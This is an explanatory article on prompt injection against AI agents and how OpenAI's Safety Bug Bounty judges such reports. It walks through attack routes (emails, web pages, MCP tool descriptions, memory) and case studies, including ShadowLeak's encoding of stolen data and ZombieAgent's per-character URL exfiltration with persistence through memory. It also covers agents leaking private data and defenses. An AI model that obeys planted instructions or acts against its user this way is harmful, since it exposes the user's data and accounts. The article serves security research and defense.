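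The attacker needs to put text somewhere the agent will later read it. Email is the easiest way, because anyone who knows the victim's address can send a message, and the victim doesn't have to open it. On the web, the attacker has to guess which pages the agent will visit. A document works if the victim gives it to ChatGPT. Hostile text can also arrive in a tool result, which is what another program returns at the agent's request, such as a list of the week's appointments.

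The attacker then has to wait until the user asks for something that involves reading the mailbox. If the request covers only today's messages, a hostile email sent yesterday has no effect.

Attackers often hide the text from people. *ShadowLeak*, a report by the security company Radware on an attack against ChatGPT, mentions tiny fonts and white-on-white text. The software that prepares a message for the model passes on the words regardless of their size or color. Hiding them is only a precaution, since the agent's user may never look at the original message.

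In one case the text came through OpenAI's own infrastructure. ChatGPT's agents work in containers, isolated environments meant to keep customers' work separate. In September 2026 Check Point Research, part of another security company, described a hidden channel through which one account could send commands to another. The containers shared an internal service that an attacker could use to inject instructions across accounts and steal data, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. OpenAI has closed that channel.

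### Why the model follows it

A language model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text. The sequence includes OpenAI's standing instructions, the user's request and everything the agent has fetched. Course slides from UT Austin describe the request and the attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens". Developers can mark where each part begins, and OpenAI trains its models to prioritize some parts over others. But models don't always follow these distinctions, and nothing in how a model computes an answer stops a sentence in an email from affecting what it does next.

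Database software once had a similar problem. Some websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a search box into a database command, which let the visitor type a command of their own. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. George Chalhoub, a researcher at University College London, told Nolan that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

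An agent that ignored every instruction in the material it fetches would be much less useful. For example, someone who asks Codex to install a program wants it to follow the installation guide. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user, and attackers write text to influence that judgment.

OpenAI says early attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include direct orders for any AI agent that visited it. Models that hadn't been trained against such tricks often obeyed. According to OpenAI, the most effective attacks now resemble the stories con artists tell employees, with a plausible business reason for each step. An agent can fall for such an attack while still carrying out the user's request, if it accepts the attacker's instructions as part of the task. This is easier when the request is vague. OpenAI advises users not to tell an agent to review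 their emails and "take whatever action is needed", since almost anything could then seem to be part of the task.

### How the agent does the damage

Even a completely deceived model can do only what the surrounding software allows. An order to search a mailbox fails if the user never connected one. An order to send a message may fail if the software first shows the message to the user and the user reads it.

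An agent logged in to a user's accounts acts with the user's authority, so the bank or email provider has no reason to refuse its requests. Security engineers call a program in this position a "confused deputy" because it uses real authority on behalf of the wrong person.

To steal data, an attacker also has to get the agent to send it somewhere. An email would work, but it might leave a copy in the user's "sent" folder. A web address is less conspicuous. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends a website the exact address of the page it requests, and websites commonly record those addresses. An attacker can have the agent add private information to the end of an address on the attacker's site. When the agent opens the address, the information appears in the site's records, even if the page doesn't exist. The user may not have to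 click anything, because software sometimes loads an address in the background to display an image or preview a link.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the system has access to private data, reads text from people the user has no reason to trust, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

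An agent is much safer if it lacks at least one of three things: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, or a way to send data out. An agent that reads private files and hostile text but can't contact anyone may give its user a misleading summary, but the attacker learns nothing. If an agent reads hostile text and can browse the web but has no private data, the attacker can send it to a website but has nothing to steal. An agent with private data and an internet connection but no exposure to outside text might still leak something by mistake, but no outsider is telling it to. Email is risky because it provides all three, since a mailbox holds private messages, accepts messages from strangers and can send replies.

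Willison's combination explains theft better than it does other harm. The attack that made an agent resign on its user's behalf needed only a hostile email and the agent's ability to send a letter. OpenAI's engineers use two broader terms from conventional security. A "source" is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a "sink" is any capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. Sending data out is one sink, and deleting a file or buying something could be others.

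Data could leave ChatGPT through many channels. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI extended to personal accounts in June 2026, restricts these channels but makes ChatGPT somewhat less convenient to use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it limits or turns off features including live web access, images in responses, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connectors and file downloads. It does not stop prompt injections from reaching the model.

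OpenAI may also overlook a route by which data can leak. ChatGPT can run code in an environment meant to be isolated, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a path from that environment to the public internet. With a single malicious prompt, an attacker could use this path to leak the user's messages and uploaded files. The attacker might persuade the user to paste the prompt into the conversation. This probably still meets OpenAI's definition of prompt injection, since a third party wrote the text, but a reviewer could reasonably ask whether the user had been careless.

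### How connectors and MCP widen the problem

Each connector gives the agent more private data to read and, usually, another place where strangers can write. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a follow-up to the company's earlier report, treats every connected service as both a source of data to steal and a possible entry point for an attacker's instructions. An attacker might put those instructions in a meeting invitation, a shared file, a customer record, a chat message or a public bug report on GitHub.

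Permissions that seem reasonable alone can also be risky in combination. If a user allows ChatGPT to read a calendar, search a file store and send email, a stranger's calendar invitation could direct the agent to find a contract and mail it out. The search and the email would both appear authorized to the services handling them. If a user connects five services, and each one holds private data and accepts text from outsiders, there are 25 combinations of entry point and target, and an attacker could go after the most sensitive files through whichever service is easiest for strangers to write to.

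Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that researchers at the security startup Hacktron started from a bug in OpenAI's community forum, took over employees' ChatGPT accounts, and reached the company's internal code repository through one employee's Codex environment. They stopped there, but wrote that connected services could theoretically have given them access to GitHub, Slack and emails. The researchers did not need prompt injection, but an attacker who hijacked an agent with the same connections could try to use them too.

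MCP gives the model text that the user may never see. An MCP server, the program that offers a service's tools through MCP, sends the AI application a written description of each tool. The model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use and how. A dishonest developer could put instructions in a description, and the model would read them before using the tool. The developer could also change the description after the user had approved the connection. The results that tools return are also text, so even an honest developer's server can pass on a stranger's hostile message.

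Suppose that something goes wrong with a calendar connected through MCP. The party best placed to fix it depends on the cause:

- If the calendar company's server fails to check whose appointments it is returning, only that company can repair the server.
- If the server correctly returns an invitation that contains a stranger's instructions, and ChatGPT follows them, OpenAI has to improve the model or the controls around it.
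- If the server's developer wrote a malicious tool description, OpenAI can block the server, but users who connected it themselves also have to remove it from any other AI application they use.

The program seems to include all of these, since the rules, as Quinn describes them, cover connected systems that can be "tricked, misconfigured, or bypassed". A researcher may still have trouble getting paid if someone else has to fix the flaw, because OpenAI might argue that a change in the calendar company's code doesn't count toward a reward. The researcher would be wise to show what OpenAI could have done to limit the damage, such as making the agent ask for confirmation before acting on an invitation.

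### The products and the open clause

The products that OpenAI names in its rules, according to SecurityWeek, are exposed to outsiders' text in different ways:

| Product | What it does for the user | Where hostile text might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Clicks and types in the user's own browser | Web pages, online documents, webmail |
| Codex | Reads, writes and runs software | Bug reports, documentation, other people's code |
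| Operator | Browses websites | Web pages |
| Connectors | Read from or act in other services | Emails, invitations, shared files, chat messages |
| Other ChatGPT tools | Research topics, store memories, preview web pages | Uploaded files, search results, shared conversations |

Codex runs code as part of its normal work, so a hijacked Codex agent can run an attacker's code. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes an attack on OpenAI's own use of Codex. OpenAI develops Codex publicly on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem, and it used a Codex agent to read new reports and suggest labels. The two researchers, from the security company Depi, wrote a report that hijacked the agent and got it to run their code. They then escaped from its sandbox, took secrets from the computer's memory and tampered with stored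 files that later steps in the process reused. They could then control what OpenAI published as the official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month.

The attack began with a prompt injection like those the Safety Bug Bounty covers, but the agent belonged to OpenAI rather than a customer, and most of the later steps exploited conventional weaknesses. The report would therefore fit better in the security program.

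OpenAI's list also covers an agent that performs "some potentially harmful action not listed above". The researcher must show that the harm is plausible and material. Unlike the prompt injection item, this clause does not mention attacker text or a victim whose agent has been hijacked, so it could cover a fraudster who uses their own agent to harm other people.

The wording probably doesn't cover an honest mistake, such as an agent that deletes the wrong folder after misunderstanding its user, although a literal reading could include one. According to ITPro, the Bugcrowd rules require a flaw that an attacker could abuse, so the researcher would need to show how someone could cause the mistake deliberately. If the attacker first has to talk the model out of a refusal, OpenAI might classify the report as a jailbreak and reject it.

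### ShadowLeak

In a 2025 test, Radware attacked Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources before it writes a report. The user had connected the agent to Gmail and allowed it to search the web. Radware sent the user an email that looked like routine business about a company restructuring but contained instructions for the agent. When the user later asked for research on that day's emails about a new employee process, Deep Research read Radware's email along with a genuine one from human resources. It took an employee's name and address from the genuine email and opened a URL that sent both to Radware's server. The user had not approved the transfer and saw no sign of it.

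Radware's first attempts failed. The agent refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the email was worded as if the user had asked for it. The researchers made progress once they learned which tool the agent used to open web pages, partly by asking it about its capabilities and partly by reading the reasoning it displayed. Even then, the agent would not put personal details in a web address. The researchers finally added an instruction to encode the details first, supposedly for security, so the software that sent the request received only a harmless-looking string of characters.

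In earlier attacks on AI assistants, data usually escaped when an image loaded on the user's screen. Here the request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers could not have seen it. Radware tested only Gmail but expected the attack to work with any service connected to Deep Research.

Radware reported the attack through Bugcrowd on June 18, 2025, and sent a more reliable version the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on September 3.

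ShadowLeak would very probably qualify under the 2026 rules. A third party's text took over a victim's agent and made it leak personal information, and Radware reported that the final version of the attack worked every time. OpenAI later reprinted much of the email as an example and put its success rate at 50 percent, which would only just meet the program's minimum. The rates may differ because they come from different versions of the email or from tests at different times. Radware submitted the attack nine months before the Safety Bug Bounty opened, so OpenAI probably accepted it under the security program's exception for verifiable security impacts.

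### ZombieAgent

OpenAI responded to such attacks by allowing ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it received them, so it could not add a name to the end of one. Radware got around this by supplying a separate, complete address for each letter and digit. The agent spelled out the stolen information by opening the matching addresses in turn, and the attacker's server recorded which ones it opened. Radware also numbered the addresses so that the server could restore the order of the characters. A block of ten characters requires 360 addresses, ten for each of the 26 letters and 10 digits.

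The security blog Embrace The Red had described a version of this idea in 2023, according to its post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. It works because an agent can leak information through any choice that an outsider can observe, even without writing a message. Each choice among 36 addresses reveals about five bits.

Radware also made the attack persist. ChatGPT's memory feature stores facts about the user for later conversations. OpenAI had tried to keep memory separate from connectors by blocking a chat from using memory after it had used a connector, but a chat could still use memory first and a connector afterward. Radware created a file that, when the user shared it with ChatGPT, saved an instruction in memory for the model to read a particular email from the attacker before answering any message. After that single share, every new conversation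 could leak data.

The data at risk included chat history, stored memories, and connected mailboxes and files. In another demonstration, Radware altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice without leaking any data. The researchers also had the agent collect addresses from the victim's inbox so the attacker's server could send the same email to the victim's contacts.

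Radware submitted its report on September 26, 2025. Bugcrowd asked for more details within two hours and reproduced the attack by September 30, but OpenAI took until December 16 to fix it.

The data theft should qualify for the Safety Bug Bounty for the same reasons as ShadowLeak, and Radware again reported that the attack worked every time. The altered medical history would fit the program's wording on harmful actions, which does not require a leak. Even if OpenAI considered ZombieAgent a variant of ShadowLeak, Bugcrowd's rules would not let it close the report as a duplicate, because OpenAI had marked ShadowLeak as resolved three weeks before the new report arrived.

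### The Lockdown Mode bypass

A 2026 case is harder to classify. ChatGPT can preview HTML web pages inside a conversation. Because a page may contain hostile code, ChatGPT confines it to a sandbox that blocks contact with outside sites unless the user agrees. Check Point found that a page could create a frame inside itself and use it to open a window outside the sandbox. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that this let an attacker steal chat messages even when the victim had turned on Lockdown Mode, and without a click in the desktop app.

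The attacker could deliver the page through a crafted prompt, a shared chat or a malicious GPT (a customized version of ChatGPT that other people can use). The window could also show a fake ChatGPT update to persuade the victim to install malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026.

If the attacker's text reliably made ChatGPT create the page and leak the conversation, the attack would fit the Safety Bug Bounty's description of prompt injection and data exfiltration. But OpenAI would probably assign the report to its security program, because the main flaw was in the sandbox's permissions and an engineer could fix it without changing the model.

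An account takeover published a week earlier, involving the same preview feature, is easier to classify. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how an attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation containing hostile code and send someone the link. When the victim opened it, the code ran with the victim's signed-in access and could read their private chats. The attack did not rely on a model mistaking the attacker's words for the user's, so it was a conventional web vulnerability and a matter for the Security Bug Bounty. OpenAI rated it P1 and fixed it on October 26, 2026.

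## What a researcher must prove

OpenAI applies two standards of proof to flaws in its agents. If a third party's text hijacks an agent, the behavior "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time." If an agent does something harmful that OpenAI has not listed, the report must indicate "plausible and material harm", but OpenAI gives no minimum reproduction rate. The Bugcrowd rules also require every issue to be consistently reproducible, according to ITPro, so a report of a harmful action that a researcher saw only once would probably be rejected in either case.

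### Why the program needs a threshold

One request is enough to prove that a server lacks a permission check, but a model's behavior varies from run to run. An agent might obey a hostile email the first time and harmlessly summarize it the next, even with the same email, user request and model.

Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that in the first year Google paid for reports of flaws in its generative AI products, reviewers who failed to reproduce a report couldn't tell whether they were making a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behavior happened only about once in a hundred tries. A reviewer needs 299 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred event. Each run of OpenAI's Deep Research takes 5 to 30 minutes, so 299 consecutive runs would take roughly one to six days. If an attack works half the time, five runs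 give a 97 percent chance of seeing it.

A threshold therefore tells reviewers when they can stop trying. OpenAI has not explained why it chose 50 percent over, say, 20.

### How many trials are enough

OpenAI's announcement also doesn't say how many times anyone has to run the attack. This matters because a short series of trials can easily mislead. Suppose each run succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of at least k successes in n runs is then

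P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs succeed. If reviewers pass any attack that succeeds in at least half of their trials, the chances of passing are:

| True success rate | At least 5 of 10 | At least 10 of 20 | At least 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.05 | Below 0.001 |
| 40% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
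| 50% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.98 | Above 0.999 |

With ten trials, reviewers would wrongly accept 15 percent of attacks whose true rate is 30 percent, and wrongly reject 5 percent of those whose true rate is 70 percent. Twenty trials would cut these errors to about 5 and 2 percent.

More trials don't help an attack that works exactly half the time. It meets OpenAI's requirement, but reviewers would reject it 38 percent of the time after 10 trials and 46 percent of the time after 100. The rejection rate is lower after 10 trials because exactly half successes, such as five in ten, counts as a pass, and that result is more likely with fewer trials.

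Researchers can also mislead reviewers, or themselves, by choosing which trials to report. Someone whose attack works 30 percent of the time could run five series of ten trials and submit only the best, which would have at least five successes 56 percent of the time. Reviewers can guard against this by running the attack themselves, but a second test also makes it harder for a borderline attack to pass. An attack that works 50 percent of the time would pass both the researcher's ten trials and the reviewer's ten only 39 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for one that works 70 percent of the time. A careful researcher would fix the number of trials in advance, report the failures too, and keep improving an attack that only just reaches the threshold.

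### What counts as an attempt

The published rules don't specify whether the 50 percent threshold applies to each attempt or to a whole attack, which may consist of many attempts. Suppose a hostile email hijacks an agent 5 percent of the time. If the attacker sends it repeatedly and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50 percent at the 14th try. A campaign of 14 emails would therefore meet the threshold if OpenAI counts it as one attack, even though each email alone falls far below it.

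OpenAI's wording favors counting each attempt separately. "The behavior" most naturally means what the agent does when it reads the text, and an email that fails 19 times out of 20 doesn't "reliably" hijack the agent. But OpenAI does not define an attempt, and a researcher could reasonably argue that real attackers send more than one email.

Repetition may help attackers less than the formula suggests, because the tries may not be independent. If an automated monitor detects the hostile text, it will probably block all 14 copies. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a test of five hijacking tasks on an agent that used a 2024 model. The average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57 percent chance, at least one of the 25 would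 almost certainly have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than the average suggests.

It is also unclear when an attempt begins. Presumably it begins when the agent reads the text, because few email attacks could reach a 50 percent success rate if days when the user never asks about email counted as failures.

The user's request also matters, because a vague one makes hijacking easier. A researcher who tests only the most favorable request could report an 80 percent success rate for an attack that rarely works in ordinary use. CAISI avoided this problem by developing its attacks on one set of user tasks and measuring them on another. OpenAI's announcement doesn't require anything similar, but a report that covers several ordinary requests would be more convincing.

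### What the threshold misses

Suppose an attacker hides text on a popular web page, 10,000 agents read it, and the attack works 2 percent of the time. The attack would hijack 200 agents on average, yet it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding five times in ten trials.

The total damage depends on how many agents read the text, how often it hijacks them and how much harm each hijack does, but the threshold covers only how often it hijacks them. The tasks in CAISI's test ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the five largest files in a user's cloud storage, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI warns that a low success rate for large-scale data theft is no reason to dismiss it.

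*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the 50 percent requirement more strongly, calling it "far too high of a burden" and proposing a much lower threshold, or possibly a single demonstrated case. Its main example is a terrorist group that needs only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. OpenAI's program excludes jailbreaks, but the argument also applies to prompt injection, because an attacker can send another email with almost no effort.

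A related disagreement concerns what counts as a vulnerability. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a view that whether a failure breaks security matters more than how the system fails. On that view, text that makes an agent leak private data exposes a vulnerability even if the text usually doesn't work.

A single success can be good evidence that the attack is real. If an agent sends a file to an address that appears only in the attacker's text, the text almost certainly caused it. But a single success can't show whether the attack works one time in five or one time in five thousand, which OpenAI needs to know to decide how urgent the repair is.

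The Bugcrowd rules may be more lenient than OpenAI's announcement. According to the forum post, under these rules OpenAI will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". The researcher has to show that the result is not a "one-off fluke". OpenAI does not explain how this fits with the 50 percent requirement, but presumably a sufficiently harmful attack can qualify below it. Someone whose attack empties a mailbox 5 percent of the time should therefore run it many more than ten times. A hundred runs would produce at least two successes 96 percent of the time, which would be enough to show that the first wasn't a fluke.

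In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* allowed a $1,337 reward for a high-impact flaw even if it was improbable, although Google required that attackers be able to trigger some kinds of AI flaw "reliably".

### What OpenAI gains from it

The threshold moves much of the testing from OpenAI to the researcher, who has to repeat the attack before submitting it. It also discourages false reports, which have become harder to recognize. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) explains that a well-written report used to be a sign of careful work, but language models now let inexperienced or dishonest people produce one easily. A reviewer can run the attack instead of relying on how well the report is written.

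A reliable demonstration also helps engineers. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI said when it raised the rewards in its security program that such a demonstration isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it. This should be at least as useful for agents, where engineers may need to find which sentence in a long email changed the model's behavior.

Engineers also need to check whether a fix has worked. If an attack succeeded half the time before the fix, an ineffective fix would be followed by ten failures in a row only about once in a thousand times. If the attack succeeded only 2 percent of the time, ten failures in a row would be likely even if the fix did nothing. It would take 149 consecutive failures to bring that probability below 5 percent.

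Even with the more reliable attack, ten failed attempts don't prove that the fix is complete. If the fix only cut the success rate from 50 to 20 percent, all ten attempts would still fail about 11 percent of the time.

These are good reasons to have a threshold, but they don't justify using the same one for every kind of harm. Paying for an attack that changes a hotel recommendation 2 percent of the time would probably waste reviewers' time. If the attack stole medical records at the same rate, it would be worth several days of testing. The exception for high-impact attacks is therefore important, and OpenAI should have included it in the announcement.

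### When the model changes before the review

The success rate can also change between the day a researcher submits a report and the day someone reviews it. Suppose an attack works 70 percent of the time on Monday, and an OpenAI model update on Wednesday cuts the rate to 30 percent. A reviewer who runs ten trials on Friday will probably reject a report that was correct when the researcher wrote it.

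Brown and Jaycox found that flaws could disappear and later reappear as developers adjusted a model, and that closely related models could respond differently to the same prompt. Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce the behavior even from a clear report with a screen recording.

OpenAI does not say in its announcement which version of the model an attack must work on. It pays for flaws in active products, so it might argue that an attack that no longer works leaves nothing to fix. Rejecting a report for that reason would be unfair to a researcher who lost a reward because of an unrelated update, and risky for users if the next update brought the flaw back. Testing the version that was live on the day of the report would be fairer, if OpenAI still had it.

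More detailed reports would at least help reviewers recognize the problem. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version a person used and how the person accessed it, such as through a website or a programming interface. Most of the reporting systems in the study asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open-ended text field. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields, the fewest of the 12 systems. A researcher reporting a hijacked agent should add the product, the model version if it is visible, the exact request and the time of each run. OpenAI could then check whether there was an update between the researcher's tests and its own.

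### What counts as plausible and material harm

OpenAI defines neither "plausible" nor "material" in its announcement. Presumably harm is plausible if a real attacker could cause it and would have some reason to, and material if it is serious enough to matter to the victim. This test is looser than the one in OpenAI's 2024 security rules, which required a "directly verifiable" effect.

Researchers can attack only their own accounts, so part of their proof has to be inference. They can show an agent emailing an invented bank statement to a second test account, but they have to infer from that what would happen to a real customer.

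Whether the harm is material often depends more on the information involved than on what the agent does. In two of the tasks CAISI tested, the agent sends a short email to someone the user has no reason to trust. One email is innocuous, but the other contains a two-factor authentication code, the temporary number a service uses to confirm a login, which could help the attacker get into the user's account. A report should therefore explain what an attacker could do with whatever the agent gave away.

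Proving the cause can be harder here than with prompt injection, because agents also make mistakes on their own. Suppose a researcher thinks an attacker can get an agent to delete the wrong folder by giving files misleading names. The researcher could run the task 100 times with misleading names and 100 times with ordinary ones. If the agent deleted the wrong folder five times, always with the misleading names, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about 3 percent of the time.

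Reviewers also have to separate what a researcher demonstrated from what the researcher says might follow. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how language models rate the severity of bug reports, notes that phrases such as "could lead to remote code execution" convey urgency. It tested eight models on 240 reports whose severity ratings the researcher and the company had already agreed on, and found that the models' errors were systematic. Human reviewers may be less easily swayed, but reports about agents are especially open to such wording because almost any unwanted action could lead to something worse.

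According to ITPro, every report must also propose a remedy, not only those that earn the top reward. For the deleted folder, the researcher could recommend that the agent show the user a list of files and ask for confirmation before deleting them.

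## How often such attacks succeed and what can be fixed

By the autumn of 2026, the leading agents resisted most prompt injections in tests. Published attack success rates for that year still range from zero to nearly 80 percent, partly because the tests measure different things.

### The newest measurements

Most of the figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results from two tests in which someone planted instructions in third-party content. OpenAI ran one with an automated attacker. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, ran the other with 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier in the year. The attackers' goals included stealing data, destroying it and making unauthorized payments.

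Anthropic also relies on Gray Swan. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a benchmark of 37 scenarios that Gray Swan created with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 is its most robust model on this benchmark so far. Digital Applied (2026) and VentureBeat took attack success rates for two older models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 respectively, from Anthropic's cards.

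| Model | Setting | Attacks | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own test | Automated attacker that revises its attacks | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan: coding, computer use, other tools | Fixed set from competitions | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same Gray Swan test | Same fixed set | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
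| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Repeated | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Single | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Repeated | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Repeated | 200 | 57.1% |

The competitors wrote Gray Swan's attacks months before Astra came out, so nobody had adjusted them to Astra's weaknesses. A determined attacker would probably do better than 8.5 percent. But Gray Swan had selected the attacks, and they were presumably stronger than most that a criminal would write unaided.

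Whether an attack succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. Attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but they usually succeeded eventually when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. An agent in a web browser works more like one using a graphical interface.

Some of the most flattering figures are for a different attack, which OpenAI's engineers call "direct" prompt injection, in which a user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or from an application's developer. Astra resisted 99.99 percent of these attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap for the previous model, which rarely failed against direct attacks but failed more often when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content, as they do in the attacks the bounty covers.

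### One attempt or many

A success rate may be the share of all attempts that worked, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The second figure matters more if the attacker can keep trying. If p is the average rate per attempt and Pₙ is the share of scenarios broken within n attempts, then

p ≤ Pₙ ≤ n × p.

The two rates are equal if the same scenarios fail every time, and Pₙ reaches n × p only if no scenario fails twice. Astra's 8.5 percent over 15 attempts could therefore mean an average of 0.6 to 8.5 percent per attempt.

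If Fable 5's 0.41 percent is the share of attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 tries at each scenario might break as many as 82 percent of the scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, the same attacker would fail in more than 99 percent of them.

By the same formula, Astra's failure rate of 0.21 percent per attempt on OpenAI's test means that 15 attempts could break at most about 3 percent of scenarios, but Gray Swan's attacks broke 8.5 percent. The way the tests count successes can't explain the difference, so Gray Swan's attacks or settings must have been harder for Astra. OpenAI's test had previously given a failure rate of 3.77 percent, presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is compatible with Sol's 27 percent on the Gray Swan test. Astra therefore seems to have improved more against OpenAI's attacks than against other people's. One likely reason is that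 OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in the test.

Attackers can try 200 wordings on an agent in their own account and send the victim only the one that works best. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, participants in a public competition in 2025 made 1.8 million attacks and got agents to break their rules more than 60,000 times, or in about 3 percent of attempts. A violation took an average of 10 to 100 queries, which one person could manage in an afternoon.

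Some results also call for caution because the tests may have been small. The two 200-attempt results for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface are exactly what attacks succeeding in 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios would give. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the safeguards made the difference in just three of them.

### Training the model to resist

One defense is to train a model on hostile text until it learns to ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task. Developers need a lot of attacks for this, and OpenAI now generates many of them automatically.

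In the December 2025 post about this work on Atlas, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when an attack succeeded. The model drafted a hostile text and sent it to a simulator, which ran the Atlas agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model could revise the text and try again several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, and OpenAI hoped this advantage would let it find attacks before they did.

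The method produced attacks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that OpenAI had not seen in its tests with human attackers or in outside reports. OpenAI retrained the agent on these attacks, and engineers used the records to find where to improve its monitoring and safety instructions.

OpenAI did not give a success rate at the time. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz, told reporters that reinforcement learning was useful but not the only thing that matters.

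In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a stronger automated attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the attacker and a group of defending models were trained against each other. The defenders were rewarded for both resisting attacks and completing their original tasks, so they couldn't succeed by refusing everything. OpenAI then had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier public competition. It found a working attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human participants.

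OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with Astra. One family of direct injections, called "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The resistance also seems to have carried over to less familiar situations. In another test, an agent came across a message board whose posts urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed the posts in 52 percent of runs, while OpenAI saw no runs in which Astra did.

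Training GPT-Red took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, though the company found no loss of ability in the models it hardened. The larger problem is that hardening a model makes a hijack less likely but not impossible. GPT-Red kept finding new attacks that worked on existing models as OpenAI trained it further.

OpenAI does not call the problem solved in either the July post or the September card. In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Astra's results are far better than anything available then, but with an 8.5 percent failure rate it is still not secure in Schneier's sense.

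### Screening text and actions

A classifier is a separate model that sorts text or actions into categories, such as safe and suspicious. In many of its products, Anthropic uses one to check what a tool returns before Claude acts on it and to flag content that looks like a planted instruction. In Claude Code, its programming agent, a second classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic points out that an attack has to get past both.

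Two layers of defense help most if they make unrelated mistakes. If each misses 10 percent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent get past both. If they miss the same 10 percent, the second layer adds nothing. An attacker who can test wordings will look for one that both layers miss.

Screening works best against attacks that reuse the same text, such as Anthropic's example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes, because staff can update a classifier much faster than they can retrain a model.

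A classifier that looks for suspicious sentences works less well when the hostile content doesn't look like an instruction. Fortune (2025) reported that soon after Atlas came out, a user demonstrated an attack in which buttons on a web page secretly copied text to the clipboard. An agent that clicks such a button hasn't followed a written instruction, so the classifier may find nothing to flag. The encoding that Radware used in ShadowLeak caused a similar problem for detecting stolen data as it was sent out.

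False alarms are another drawback. If an agent reads 200 pages a day and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless page in 200, false alarms will interrupt the user about once a day. Running a second model also uses computing power.

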